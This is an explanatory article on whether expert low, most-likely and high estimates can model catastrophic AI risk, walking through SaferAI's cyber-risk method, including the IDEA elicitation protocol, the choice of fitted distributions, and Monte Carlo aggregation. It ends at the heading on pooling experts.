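# Can Expert Three-Point Estimates Be Used to Model Catastrophic AI Risk?

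## What are three-point estimates, and why do AI risk models rely on them?

A three-point estimate describes an uncertain quantity with a low value, a most likely value and a high value. For example, an expert might estimate the chance that one step of a cyberattack succeeds with a low value of 20%, a most likely value of 50% and a high value of 90%. AI risk modelers take many of their inputs in this form because the events they study have rarely or never happened, and no historical data provides the numbers they need.

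The 20/50/90 estimate comes from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). It applies to one step of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a small firm's data and demand payment. In that step, called "execution", the attackers' own code runs on the victim's machines. The team, at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, made the estimate itself, for attackers with little or no help from AI, and marked its source material as weak. One source was a security company's count, in which 6% of alerts in early 2025 concerned suspicious scripts of a kind that attackers often use. Another suggested that about half of companies, not necessarily small ones, had advanced detection software. Neither figure measures how often attackers get their code to run, so the team had to use judgement to estimate that.

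The team saw a 5% chance that the true value lies below 20% and a 5% chance that it lies above 90%, so the two ends mark a 90% range rather than absolute limits. When SaferAI questions outside experts, it asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the range contains the true value. Without the fourth answer, a reader cannot tell whether an expert means the range to be right nine times in ten or only six. Experts are well calibrated when their stated confidence matches their coverage, the share of their ranges that contain the true value.

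Expert elicitation uses structured procedures to obtain experts' judgements as numbers, with reasons. SaferAI follows the IDEA protocol: experts estimate alone, discuss, and estimate again, and analysts then pool the second estimates into one distribution or number. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan (2014) held that such judgements can be a valuable addition to other evidence for policy. He also warned, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, against treating them as a cheap replacement for doing the science.

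### What the three numbers mean

The middle number is the mode, the most likely value. It can be far from the median, which the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, and from the mean, the probability-weighted average. Suppose five ransomware attacks cost their victims $10,000, $10,000, $20,000, $60,000 and $900,000. The mode is $10,000, the median $20,000 and the mean $200,000. An insurer that uses the mode to budget for a hundred similar attacks would set aside $1 million, when the expected cost is $20 million. Because experts provide the mode but expected damage depends on the mean, analysts estimate the mean by fitting a curve to the three numbers, such as the PERT distribution, which has a single peak, fixed lower and upper limits, and a mean of (low + 4 × most likely + high) / 6.

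The width of the range is easy to misread because it might express aleatory variability or epistemic uncertainty. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) explains the difference with a die. Aleatory variability is the randomness in which face comes up, and it remains however well one knows the die. Epistemic uncertainty is not knowing what is on the faces, which one could resolve by inspecting the die.

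Both kinds of uncertainty are present in the ransomware case. Even if researchers established that exactly half of all attempts succeed at execution, the result of any single attempt would still be uncertain. SaferAI's range covers only the epistemic part, meaning that the average success rate over many attempts might be as low as 20% or as high as 90%. It does not describe variation between firms, from a 20% success rate against well-defended ones to 90% against careless ones. An expert who gives a range for that variation is estimating a different quantity, and nobody could detect the mistake from the three numbers alone.

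### Risk as scenario, likelihood and consequence

The success rate of one attack step is not yet a risk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each line of the answer is a triplet of scenario, likelihood and consequence, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. (These have nothing to do with the three points of an estimate. An expert may give three points for the likelihood and three more for the consequence.)

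Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" because they thought a single number could not convey the idea of risk. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths and a certainty of 100 deaths both come to 100 expected deaths, yet hardly anyone would regard them as the same situation. They wanted a curve showing how likely each level of damage is, and then a family of curves to show the analyst's uncertainty about the curve itself.

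Kaplan and Garrick reserved "frequency" for how often something would happen if the situation could be repeated many times, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. In one of their examples, a turbine at a particular power plant shuts down unexpectedly with some frequency. Nobody knows that frequency exactly, so the analyst expresses the uncertainty as a probability distribution over the possible frequencies. An expert who gives 20%, 50% and 90% for a success rate is using three values to roughly describe such a distribution.

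They defined probability for one-off events using a lottery basket of a thousand numbered coupons. Someone who calls an event 63.2% likely is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. On this view, a shortage of data is no reason to avoid probability, and they wrote that when data are insufficient, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability".

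### Where the data run out

Researchers who study long-range policy have been less sure. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the research institute RAND, used the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the model that connects the driving forces to the outcome, the probability distributions for the model's uncertain quantities, and how to value different outcomes. Its test case was global sustainable development over a century.

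Catastrophic AI risk fits the first two parts of the definition well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describes both the structure of the scenarios and the values of key parameters as contested. Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.001, while a group of concerned participants put it at 0.25, which is 250 times higher. Scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system don't even have a baseline without AI to start from. Catastrophic AI risk also fits the third part, at least at the extreme end. SaferAI can count ransomware damage in dollars, but there is no agreed unit for measuring both a stolen database and human extinction.

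In common cybercrime, by contrast, intrusions happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics, as Lohn notes. Analysts can also lay out the chain of events from break-in to loss, though attackers' motives and new methods remain hard to predict. The field has its own tools, such as Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a framework for companies that splits cyber risk into how often threats arise, how vulnerable the target is and how large the loss would be.

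These data mostly describe attacks by people, though. An AI risk model needs to estimate uplift, the increase in an attacker's success, volume of attacks or damage that comes from using AI, and Murray and colleagues report a shortage of data on harm that can be linked directly to AI. Even their estimate for an attack without AI had to rely on indirect evidence. Deep uncertainty therefore applies to part of the cyber models, because there is usable if patchy data on the baseline but very little on how a new AI system changes it.

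### Why quiet years prove little

Decades without a catastrophe are weaker evidence that one is unlikely than they may seem. If events arrive independently at a steady average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−*rn*). Setting this chance to 5% gives *rn* = 2.996, so the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no events in *n* years would be less than 5%.

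Doctors know this as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths, where *n* is the number of patients.

After twenty years without a catastrophe, the bound is 3/20, so we can rule out only rates above about 15% a year, or roughly one event every seven years. Ruling out rates above 1% a year would take 300 years without a catastrophe. According to Murray and colleagues, the US aviation regulator requires that catastrophic failure conditions occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by counting failures alone would take three billion hours without one. Thousands of aircraft can accumulate those hours at the same time, but we have only one world in which to observe whether an AI-assisted pandemic occurs.

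Assuming a steady rate is also generous, because years before an AI system existed are evidence about a world without it. A record without attacks is still useful, and Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on that risk. But an upper bound is a poor estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire in later calculations, and recommends a candid judgement that uses all the available information. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such bounds, as they would for an attack with many steps.

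Breaking an unprecedented event into steps for which there are past data helps, but the estimates still depend on judgement. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, describe two estimates of the risk that experiments with modified influenza viruses start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which combines the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance that biosecurity fails, but they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude because of judgements about which data to use and how to interpret them. Beard and colleagues wanted existential risk researchers to make more use of structured elicitation, which at least documents those judgements.

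### Why a range, and why not just test the AI

Asking experts for a range takes longer than asking for one number, but it shows how uncertain they are. With a single number, someone who has studied thousands of intrusions and someone who is guessing might both answer "50%". If a thousand attacks reach the execution step, SaferAI's estimate allows for anything from 200 to 900 successes.

Ranges also help show how much two estimates disagree. To test its review process, the SaferAI team replaced its execution estimate with a false one of 60/85/95 and wrote a new rationale for it, citing the same 6% of alerts as a sign that malicious scripts are hard to detect. The reviewer, a cybersecurity expert who knew that some values might be false but not which, found the numbers a little high and suggested 40/60/80. The team took this as support for its original estimate. It does give some support, but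 this was only one reviewer, and the false figures may have pulled his answer upwards. If the team had given only 50% and the reviewer only 60%, they would have seemed to disagree, even though his range lies entirely inside the team's original one.

Lohn doubts that experts should be asked for probabilities at all, even with ranges. He uses the example of a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden faces. Judging by the visible faces, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six faces is known to have a star, so the evidence firmly supports only 1/6, and the chance could be as high as 4/6 if all the hidden faces have stars. An expert's estimate of "33%" doesn't show these differences. For AI catastrophes, where most of the relevant facts are unknown, Lohn prefers measures that report evidence and ignorance separately. Modellers who still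 use probabilities hope that a wide enough range will account for what experts don't know.

Another way to avoid experts would be to measure the AI system itself. Developers already do this with benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that show what a system can do, and their safety policies require protections once it reaches certain capability levels. But measuring capabilities is not enough to estimate risk. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish risk from hazard with the example of an ocean, which is a hazard for everyone but a much greater risk to cross in a rowboat than on a large liner. A capability is likewise a hazard, and the harm that follows depends on factors a benchmark doesn't measure: how many criminals use the capability, how often they attack, which defences they meet, and how much the victim loses in each successful attack.

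Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts to connect benchmark results to real-world risk. They ask, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a given benchmark task were the hardest coding task its AI model could solve. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act now also calls for developers to model risk using "state of the art" methods, although, as Jackson and colleagues observe, the code does not define them and the field has no consensus on what they are.

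### Three uses with different demands

How accurate the estimates must be depends on their use. The least demanding use is finding which steps most affect a scenario's outcome. In SaferAI's ransomware example, the steps attackers must complete include running their code (20% to 90%), gaining administrator rights (25% to 90%) and collecting confidential files (75% to 95%). The model multiplies the chances of these steps, so moving execution from the bottom of its range to the top multiplies the attackers' overall chance of success by 4.5, while doing the same for file collection multiplies it by less than 1.3. Research money should therefore go to execution first, regardless of the number of attackers or the size of the ransom. This ranking would change only if the relative widths of the ranges were wrong, for instance if the estimators were far too confident about file collection but not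 about the other steps.

Comparing options by cost requires accurate estimates of total damage, as well as of the proportion each option prevents. Suppose that a safeguard halves the number of attacks, and that the model overstates the number of attackers threefold. Estimated damage is then three times too high both with and without the safeguard, so the estimated reduction of half is still correct. But the estimated saving in dollars is also three times too high, which can make a safeguard look worth its price when it is not. Kaplan and Garrick thought that decisions always come down to such comparisons, because a risk is acceptable only as part of the option with the best mix of cost, benefit and risk.

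The most demanding use of these estimates is to state an absolute level of risk, such as an X% probability of more than $Y in damage a year, and compare it with a fixed limit, as aviation does. Shared errors do not cancel out here, and every scenario the modellers left out makes the total too low. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up breadth for detail and do not calculate a total. A claim that rests on all the estimates also warrants less confidence than each estimate does alone, a problem called confidence loss. Murray and colleagues accept that this partly applies to their method, but believe they can still make overall claims with high confidence by using ranges and Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random input values to produce a distribution for the result.

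## How does a risk model turn experts' ranges into a risk figure?

SaferAI's method has six steps. The team chooses attack scenarios, splits each one into factors, estimates those factors for a world without AI, picks benchmarks to indicate what an AI system can do, asks experts how such a system would change each factor, and combines the answers. Murray and colleagues described the method in general terms in December 2025. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

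The risk figure for each scenario comes from one equation:

expected damage per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An actor can be one person or a gang. If ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year, succeed one time in ten and cause $100,000 of damage per success, the expected damage is $20 million a year. The team estimates actors and attempts separately because AI could affect them for different reasons. It could draw new criminals into a type of attack that used to need too much skill, and help existing criminals work faster.

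### Choosing scenarios and splitting them into factors

The team describes each scenario by its attacker, target and method. Its example lists of these allow 560 combinations, far too many to model in detail. The team removed near-duplicates and implausible pairings, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favoured attacks that had been common and that AI seemed likely to help with. This left nine scenarios, ranging from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a state's best hackers.

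One of the nine is a ransomware attack on a small firm with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are a gang of about ten people with around $1 million. They break in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copy confidential files, encrypt the originals, and threaten to publish the copies unless the firm pays.

To split this attack into steps, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods under 14 objectives, or "tactics". The team kept only the tactics whose failure would ruin the attack, which left 11. It omitted "persistence" (keeping access after a reboot or password change) because many gangs now finish too quickly to need it. It also omitted the theft of login details, because it had already counted this as a way of gaining administrator rights, and counting it twice would make the attack look harder than it is.

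Splitting an attack into smaller steps makes the questions easier for experts to answer and the steps easier to match to benchmarks. But the modellers then have to specify the routes an attacker could take, and they will miss some that an expert thinking about the whole attack might have allowed for. Experts may also picture different methods when they answer, so their combined estimates might not describe any attack that could really happen.

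Even the 11 steps are broad. A ransomware gang has to run its code on many machines, but the experts give one probability for succeeding at execution throughout the attack. Suppose the gang needs to succeed on three machines and has an 80% chance on each. The overall chance is 51% if the three attempts are independent, but 80% if a trick that works on the first machine always works on the others. Experts have to account for how the attempts are related in their heads.

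### Estimating the baseline without AI

The baseline is each factor's value if attackers had no useful help from AI. The team mostly used statistics from before criminals widely adopted AI, and had a cybersecurity expert review each baseline model. When the reviewer suggested different values, the team usually accepted them.

Nobody publishes a count of the gangs in the ransomware scenario, so Murray and colleagues estimated it by multiplying fractions. They assumed that there are 700 affiliates, the gangs and individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware rented from its developers, and that about 200 of these are ten-person gangs. They then assumed that 40% of the gangs target firms of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those break in through software flaws. This gives about nine gangs, which they rounded to ten. They used more pessimistic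 and more optimistic fractions to get a low value of 1 and a high value of 40.

This calculation lets a critic replace any of the fractions and see how the estimate changes. But the figure of 700 affiliates is also an assumption (three large ransomware groups with 150 affiliates each, and five smaller ones with 50), and the team used it for all three values. If there were 1,400 affiliates, the estimate would be about 2/20/80 instead of 1/10/40. The range from 1 to 40 leaves out uncertainty about the number of affiliates, which is one of the largest uncertainties in the calculation.

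The team estimated that a gang makes 75/200/500 attempts each year, and it reached the middle value by comparing three figures. Ten people would have time for about 150 attempts. Victim counts and court cases suggested three or four successful attacks per person per year, or about 350 attempts for the gang if 10% succeed. A gang that wanted one paid ransom a month would need 400 attempts if 10% succeed and 30% of those victims pay. The team chose 200 because it gave more weight to the limit on working time.

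Two of these figures, 350 and 400, depend on the 10% success rate, which comes from another part of the same model. If the true rate were 20%, both would fall by half. The estimate of attempts therefore depends partly on the estimated success rate, even though the equation treats the two as separate factors.

### Linking benchmarks to attacks

The next step is to find benchmarks that can stand in for an AI system's usefulness to attackers. The team wanted benchmarks with realistic tasks that it could rank by difficulty. It also wanted benchmarks that the best systems could not yet complete in full, because once every leading system gets full marks, a benchmark can't show which is more dangerous. It considered about two dozen and kept two. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, with difficulty measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench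 consists of 40 real software flaws from programmes in which companies reward people for finding them.

Some of the scenarios depend on social engineering, which means tricking people into giving attackers access, but neither benchmark tests it. Experts therefore have to guess how well a system that can solve a certain puzzle would write a deceptive email.

The team first tried this kind of question in a pilot, a two-hour online workshop described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). They told the experts that criminals developing malware to attack a large company would succeed 25% of the time without a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots. They then presented five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each task,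 they asked how likely the criminals would be to succeed with an LLM's help if that task were "the hardest task that the LLM can solve".

Seven experts answered for all five tasks, and the team discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question. The wording leaves room for misunderstanding, since a system might solve a task once and then fail at it the next nine times. The December method is more precise and defines the "hardest task" as one that the system solves, along with the easier ones, more than nine times out of ten, while usually failing at anything harder. The team also encourages experts to consider what else such a system could probably do, beyond the skills that the task requires.

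The experts answer questions about hypothetical systems, so their estimates still apply when a new AI system comes out. Developers can test the new system on the benchmark, find the hardest task it solves reliably, and look up the experts' estimates for that task. If the result falls between tasks that have estimates, the modellers interpolate. The estimates assume that attackers have full use of the system, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they have a version without safeguards. The team suggests that modellers could later add another factor for the chance that attackers get this access.

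### The IDEA protocol and its four questions

IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. For the ransomware scenario, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine gave estimates in two rounds and wrote down their reasons. Between the rounds, they discussed their disagreements in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

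The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. The experts do not have to agree, so anyone who still disagrees with the rest can keep their original estimate.

For each factor and each benchmark task, the experts answer the protocol's four questions in this order: lowest plausible value, highest plausible value, best guess, and confidence in the range. The order is meant to reduce overconfidence. An expert who began with a best guess of 50% might add and subtract 10 points to get a range. Considering the extremes first makes this less likely, and the fourth question lets experts admit that their range might be too narrow.

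The ransomware model has ten factors for the experts to estimate at five levels of AI capability, so each expert makes 50 estimates. Each estimate takes four questions, so an expert gives 200 numbers in the first round and 200 more in the second, plus written reasons. To keep the number down, the team does not ask about steps that succeed at least 85% of the time without AI, because AI has little room to improve them. Because of the effort involved, the team used human experts only for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, it had an LLM answer in the role of five different cybersecurity experts.

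### Fitting a curve to the answers

The sixth step begins by turning each expert's answers into a probability distribution. A 90% range leaves a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. If the expert were only 80% confident in the same range, each of those chances would be 10%, and the distribution would have to be wider.

The team models probabilities with the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves that cover only values between 0 and 1, so the simulation can never draw a success rate above 100%. Two parameters determine the curve's shape, and a computer searches for the pair that best fits the expert's answers.

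The fit is usually approximate because a Beta curve has only two parameters to match three numbers. For example, the team estimated 20/50/90 for execution. A humped Beta curve that peaks at 50% is symmetrical, so if it has a 5% chance of a value below 20%, it also has a 5% chance of a value above 80%, not 90%. The fitted curve's peak, ends or both must therefore differ from the team's estimate.

The team uses the PERT distribution for numbers of actors, numbers of attempts and dollars of damage, which have no natural upper limit. The team keeps the curve's peak at the best guess and adjusts its outer limits to fit the expert's range. If the estimate is 1/10/40 gangs, for example, the upper limit has to be more than 40, because the team saw a 5% chance that the true number is higher. The formula for the PERT mean then uses these fitted limits instead of the expert's low and high values.

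### AND, OR and CHOICE

The model also needs rules for combining the steps of an attack. For example, attackers might have a 30% chance of success with a deceptive email and a 40% chance with a software flaw.

Suppose attackers have two methods, one with a 30% chance of success and the other with a 40% chance. If the attack needs both to succeed, the AND rule multiplies the chances, giving 12%. If either is enough and the attackers can try both, the OR rule applies. They fail only if both methods fail, which has a chance of 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so they succeed 58% of the time. This assumes that failing with one method does not make failure with the other more likely.

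Sometimes either method is enough, but the attackers can try only one. Murray and colleagues give the example of a thief who could smuggle data out through a hidden network channel or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but would risk exposure by trying both. They use a CHOICE rule for such cases. With the numbers above, the chance of success would be 30% or 40%, depending on which method the attackers choose.

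The main steps of an attack always follow the AND rule. Multiplying their chances of success is valid because the experts estimate each chance assuming the earlier steps succeeded. If execution succeeds in 500 of 1,000 attempts, the 70% chance of gaining administrator rights applies only to those 500.

### A worked example

The table shows the team's baseline estimates for three steps of the ransomware attack. In the table, each step's low and high values are the minimum and maximum of a PERT distribution, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

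| Step | Low | Best guess | High | PERT mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution (running code on the victim's machines) | 20% | 50% | 90% | 51.7% |
| Privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) | 25% | 70% | 90% | 65.8% |
| Collection (gathering confidential files) | 75% | 90% | 95% | 88.3% |
| All three steps | | 31.5% | | 30.0% |

The best guesses multiply to 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 31.5%, and the means multiply to about 30%. Suppose these three steps are the whole attack, 100 actors each make 20 attempts a year, and each success costs the victim $0.2 million. These last three values are invented. At the 30% rate, the 2,000 attempts would lead to about 600 successes and $120 million of expected damage a year.

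The example is simpler than the real model. The real attack has more steps, and the team puts its overall chance of success at around 10%, a third of the figure here. The team also treats the experts' low and high values as the 5th and 95th percentiles, so its fitted curves extend beyond them. Using different curves or pooling the experts' estimates differently would also change the total.

Using means instead of best guesses made little difference to the three probabilities combined. The mean is slightly above the best guess for execution and slightly below it for the other two, so the changes partly cancelled out. The difference is larger for quantities with a long upper tail. The team's best guesses of 10 gangs and 200 attempts each also give 2,000 attempts a year. If we again treat the ends as limits, the means are 13.5 gangs and 229 attempts each, which give about 3,100 attempts a year,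 so multiplying the best guesses misses about a third of the expected attempts.

The model represents AI's effect as changes to the factors. Suppose experts thought an AI system would increase the number of actors from 100 to 130, the attempts per actor from 20 to 30, and the mean chance of execution from 52% to 62%, and leave everything else the same. Expected damage would rise from $120 million to about $280 million, an uplift of 2.3 times, even though no single factor rose by more than half.

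### The Monte Carlo loop

The worked example produces one number and ignores the ranges. An analyst could try to include them by multiplying all the low values and then all the high values, which would give expected damage of between $15 million and $308 million. But this range is far too wide if the errors in the three estimates are unrelated, because it would then be very unlikely for all three true values to be at the same end of their ranges. Monte Carlo simulation takes this into account by repeating four steps many times:

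1. Choose one expert at random, with the same chance for each.
2. Draw one value for every factor from the curves fitted to that expert's answers.
3. Combine the values, using the rules for the attack steps and then the risk equation.
4. Record the expected damage.

In the example, one draw might have success rates of 40%, 75% and 85%, which multiply to 25.5% and give $102 million. Another might have 65%, 80% and 92%, which give $191 million. If only the three success rates vary, and they vary independently, the draws would average $120 million with a standard deviation of $38 million, and about two thirds would fall between $80 million and $160 million.

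Taking every factor from one expert at a time preserves the disagreement between experts, so the final distribution can have two separate peaks if the experts fall into two groups. Suppose one expert thinks two steps each have a 20% chance of success, and another thinks they each have an 80% chance. The first believes attackers complete both steps 4% of the time, and the second believes 64%. If the simulation took the estimate for one step from each expert, it would get 16%, which neither believes.

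The average of the finished set of draws is the expected damage, and the ratio between the averages with and without AI is the uplift. If 1,500 out of 10,000 draws are above $160 million, the analyst can report a 15% chance that the expected annual damage is higher than that.

Each draw represents a possible value for the expected damage, meaning the average per year, and the simulation does not model how damage varies from year to year around that average. Suppose everyone agreed that a certain attack would succeed once a century and cost $10 billion. Every draw would then be $100 million, and the model would show no uncertainty, although the damage in any particular year would almost certainly be either nothing or $10 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount. Calculating that would require a second loop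 that simulates individual years within each draw, which they left out to keep the first version simple.

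## How much of the result comes from the analyst's choices?

Many probability distributions fit the same low value, best guess and high value, so an analyst who wants to run a simulation has to pick one. The analyst also has to decide what the expert meant by each number and how to pool experts who disagree. These decisions barely affect the result for some inputs but change it severalfold for others, even though the experts' answers stay the same.

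### One estimate, four curves

Suppose an analyst asks how much damage the next successful attack of a certain kind will do. An expert gives a low value of $0.1 million, a best guess of $1 million and a high value of $50 million. (In SaferAI's models the range covers the average damage per attack, but the arithmetic is the same.)

The simplest option is a triangular distribution, which rises in a straight line from the low value to the best guess, then falls in a straight line to the high value. Its mean is the average of the three numbers, (0.1 + 1 + 50) / 3, or about $17 million. A PERT distribution with the same three numbers has a mean of (0.1 + 4 × 1 + 50) / 6, or about $9 million, because it gives the best guess four times the weight of either end. That weight is a convention, and nothing in the expert's answer supports it over the triangular distribution's equal weights.

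Both curves rule out damage above $50 million. If the expert thought there was a 5% chance of more, the analyst can raise the PERT curve's upper limit, much as SaferAI does. With the lower limit at zero, the upper limit has to be about $109 million, which raises the mean to about $19 million. But the stretched curve no longer matches the expert's low value. It gives a 5% chance of damage below $1.3 million, while the expert's 5% point was $0.1 million.

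A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the damage follows a bell curve, has a long upper tail and no upper limit. Murray and colleagues name it as an alternative for costs, which they left out to keep their first version simple rather than because they thought it unsuitable. It has two parameters, μ and σ, the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm. If the expert's ends are the 5% and 95% points, which lie 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle of a bell curve, then:

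μ = (ln 0.1 + ln 50) / 2 = 0.805

σ = (ln 50 − ln 0.1) / (2 × 1.645) = 1.889

The curve's mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), or about $13 million. Its mode is e^(μ − σ²), or about $63,000, which is below even the expert's low value. The curve has only two parameters, so it can match only two of the expert's three numbers, and the best guess has no effect on it.

| Curve | Mode | Median | Mean | Chance of more than $1 million | Chance of more than $100 million |
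|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular, ends as limits | $1 million | $15.0 million | $17.0 million | 98% | 0% |
| PERT, ends as limits | $1 million | $7.2 million | $9.0 million | 93% | 0% |
| PERT, 5% chance above the high value | $1 million | $14.8 million | $18.8 million | 96% | Almost 0% |
| Lognormal, ends as 5% and 95% points | $0.06 million | $2.2 million | $13.3 million | 66% | 2.2% |

The highest of the four curves' means is about twice the lowest. The curves differ more on extreme losses. Only the lognormal curve gives a real chance of damage above $100 million, and those rare cases account for about 45% of its mean. An insurer covering losses above that level would charge almost nothing under the other three curves.

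The choice between a triangular and a PERT distribution matters much less for most probabilities than for numbers of attackers, numbers of attempts and dollars of damage, where the high value can be hundreds of times the low one. For SaferAI's execution estimate of 20/50/90, the triangular mean is 53.3%, barely above the PERT mean of 51.7%.

The analyst's choice of curve can change the estimated effect of AI on damage, even when the expert's answers are the same. If AI doubles all three of the expert's numbers, the mean doubles under every curve, so the choice makes no difference. But if AI raises only the best guess, from $1 million to $5 million, the estimates differ. With the expert's low and high numbers as limits, the PERT mean rises by 30% and the triangular mean by 8%. The lognormal mean doesn't change.

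### What the best guess might mean

All of the PERT and triangular curves above treat the best guess of $1 million as the mode, and they imply at least a 93% chance that the damage will exceed it. This would surprise an expert who meant the best guess as a median, with the damage equally likely to be more or less than $1 million.

Even if the analyst reads the best guess as a median, the mean depends on which end of the expert's range the curve is fitted to. A lognormal curve with a median of $1 million and a 5% chance of damage above $50 million has a mean of about $17 million. If the curve has the same median but is fitted to the low value instead, with a 5% chance of damage below $0.1 million, the mean is only $2.7 million. The expert's range is lopsided even on a logarithmic scale, because the high value is 50 times the best guess and the low value is a tenth of it, so the analyst must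 either discard one end or use a more flexible curve.

The expert might also have had the mean in mind. An expert at an insurer could have divided last year's total payouts by the number of claims and got $1 million. In that case the expected damage is $1 million, and an analyst who treats the figure as a mode will overstate the damage by 9 to 19 times, depending on the curve. The opposite mistake, treating a mode as a mean, understates the damage by the same factor.

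There is little evidence on which of these values experts give. In their cyber report, Murray and colleagues write that experts tend to report the mode, and that it is also the easiest value for them to give accurately. They cite only one article, from 2015, which is thin support for an assumption that affects nearly every input in their models. Even if the tendency is real, some experts on a panel would still answer differently from the rest. Under the IDEA protocol, experts give a "best guess" and each interprets the phrase for themselves.

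Analysts could check fairly easily whether an expert's best guess is a median. They could ask whether the expert would bet at even odds that the damage will be above $1 million. An expert who would eagerly take that bet has not given a median. They could also show the expert the fitted curve and point out that it implies a 93% chance of damage above the best guess. Either check would add to a task that already requires hundreds of numbers from each person, so it makes sense to reserve them for the most lopsided estimates.

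Murray and colleagues warn against averaging the experts' modes directly, whatever the experts mean by them, because the average of several modes is generally not the mode, median or mean of the pooled distribution.

### What the ends might mean

If an analyst treats "highest plausible" as a maximum when the expert meant a 95% point, the PERT mean in the damage example falls from about $19 million to $9 million. The reverse mistake doubles the mean and assigns some probability to losses that the expert thought impossible.

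The protocol's fourth question, about confidence in the range, is supposed to prevent this. It helps, but some curves are extremely sensitive to the answer. With the lognormal curve and the same range of $0.1 million to $50 million, the mean is $5.5 million if the expert is 98% confident, $13 million at 90%, and $42 million at 80%. At 50%, the lowest confidence the question allows, the mean is about $91 billion for a single attack.

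The $91 billion damage figure comes from the upper tail of the curve, which the expert did not describe. An expert who says their range has a 50% chance of being right does not mean to predict damage that large. An analyst can prevent this result by capping the damage, for instance at the value of the largest possible victim, but the cap is another input that did not come from the expert.

An expert's confidence in the range also doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided between values below the range and values above it. Analysts usually split it equally, but an expert might be almost sure that damage won't fall below the low value and put most of the remaining probability above the high one. The mean would then be higher than under an equal split. Analysts couldn't tell this from the four answers, but they could if they also asked for the chance that damage exceeds the high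 value.

### Rescaling ranges to a common confidence level

Experts on the same panel often state different levels of confidence in their ranges. To make the ranges comparable, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (2018), stretch or shrink each one in proportion to the expert's confidence:

new low = best guess − (best guess − low) × S / C

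new high = best guess + (high − best guess) × S / C

Here C is the confidence the expert stated and S is the common level. Suppose an expert gives a best guess of 50% and a range of 40% to 70%, and is 60% confident in that range. To rescale it to 90% confidence, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives a range of 35% to 80%.

The formula is easy to explain and to check by hand, but it assumes that a range's coverage grows in proportion to its width. This is true only if all values on the same side of the best guess are equally likely. Most people think values near their best guess are more likely than values far from it, so each extra bit of coverage requires a larger extension. For a bell curve, going from 50% to 90% coverage means making the range 2.4 times as wide, but the formula makes it only 1.8 times as wide. The resulting "90%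 range" would contain about 78% of the distribution. The formula's error is therefore largest for the experts who acknowledged that their ranges were too narrow.

Rescaling also breaks down for small probabilities. An expert might give a best guess of 1%, a low value of 0.1% and a high value of 5%, with 50% confidence. Rescaling to 90% gives a low end of 1 − 0.9 × 1.8 = −0.62%, which is impossible. An analyst could cut the range off at zero, but this would allow for the event having no chance of happening, when the expert's low value was one in a thousand.

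Analysts can avoid negative probabilities by stretching the range on the logarithm of the odds instead of on the probability itself. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. With the same factor of 1.8, this method gives a range of 0.016% to 16%, while the linear formula, cut off at zero, gives 0% to 8.2%. The top of the range, which matters most in an estimate of catastrophic risk, is about twice as high with the first method.

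SaferAI fits its curves directly to each expert's stated confidence, so its simulation does not need the formula. This method assumes a Beta or PERT curve instead of a flat distribution. That is an improvement, because these curves at least have a peak, but the ends of the rescaled range still depend on a shape the analyst chose.

### Pooling experts who disagree

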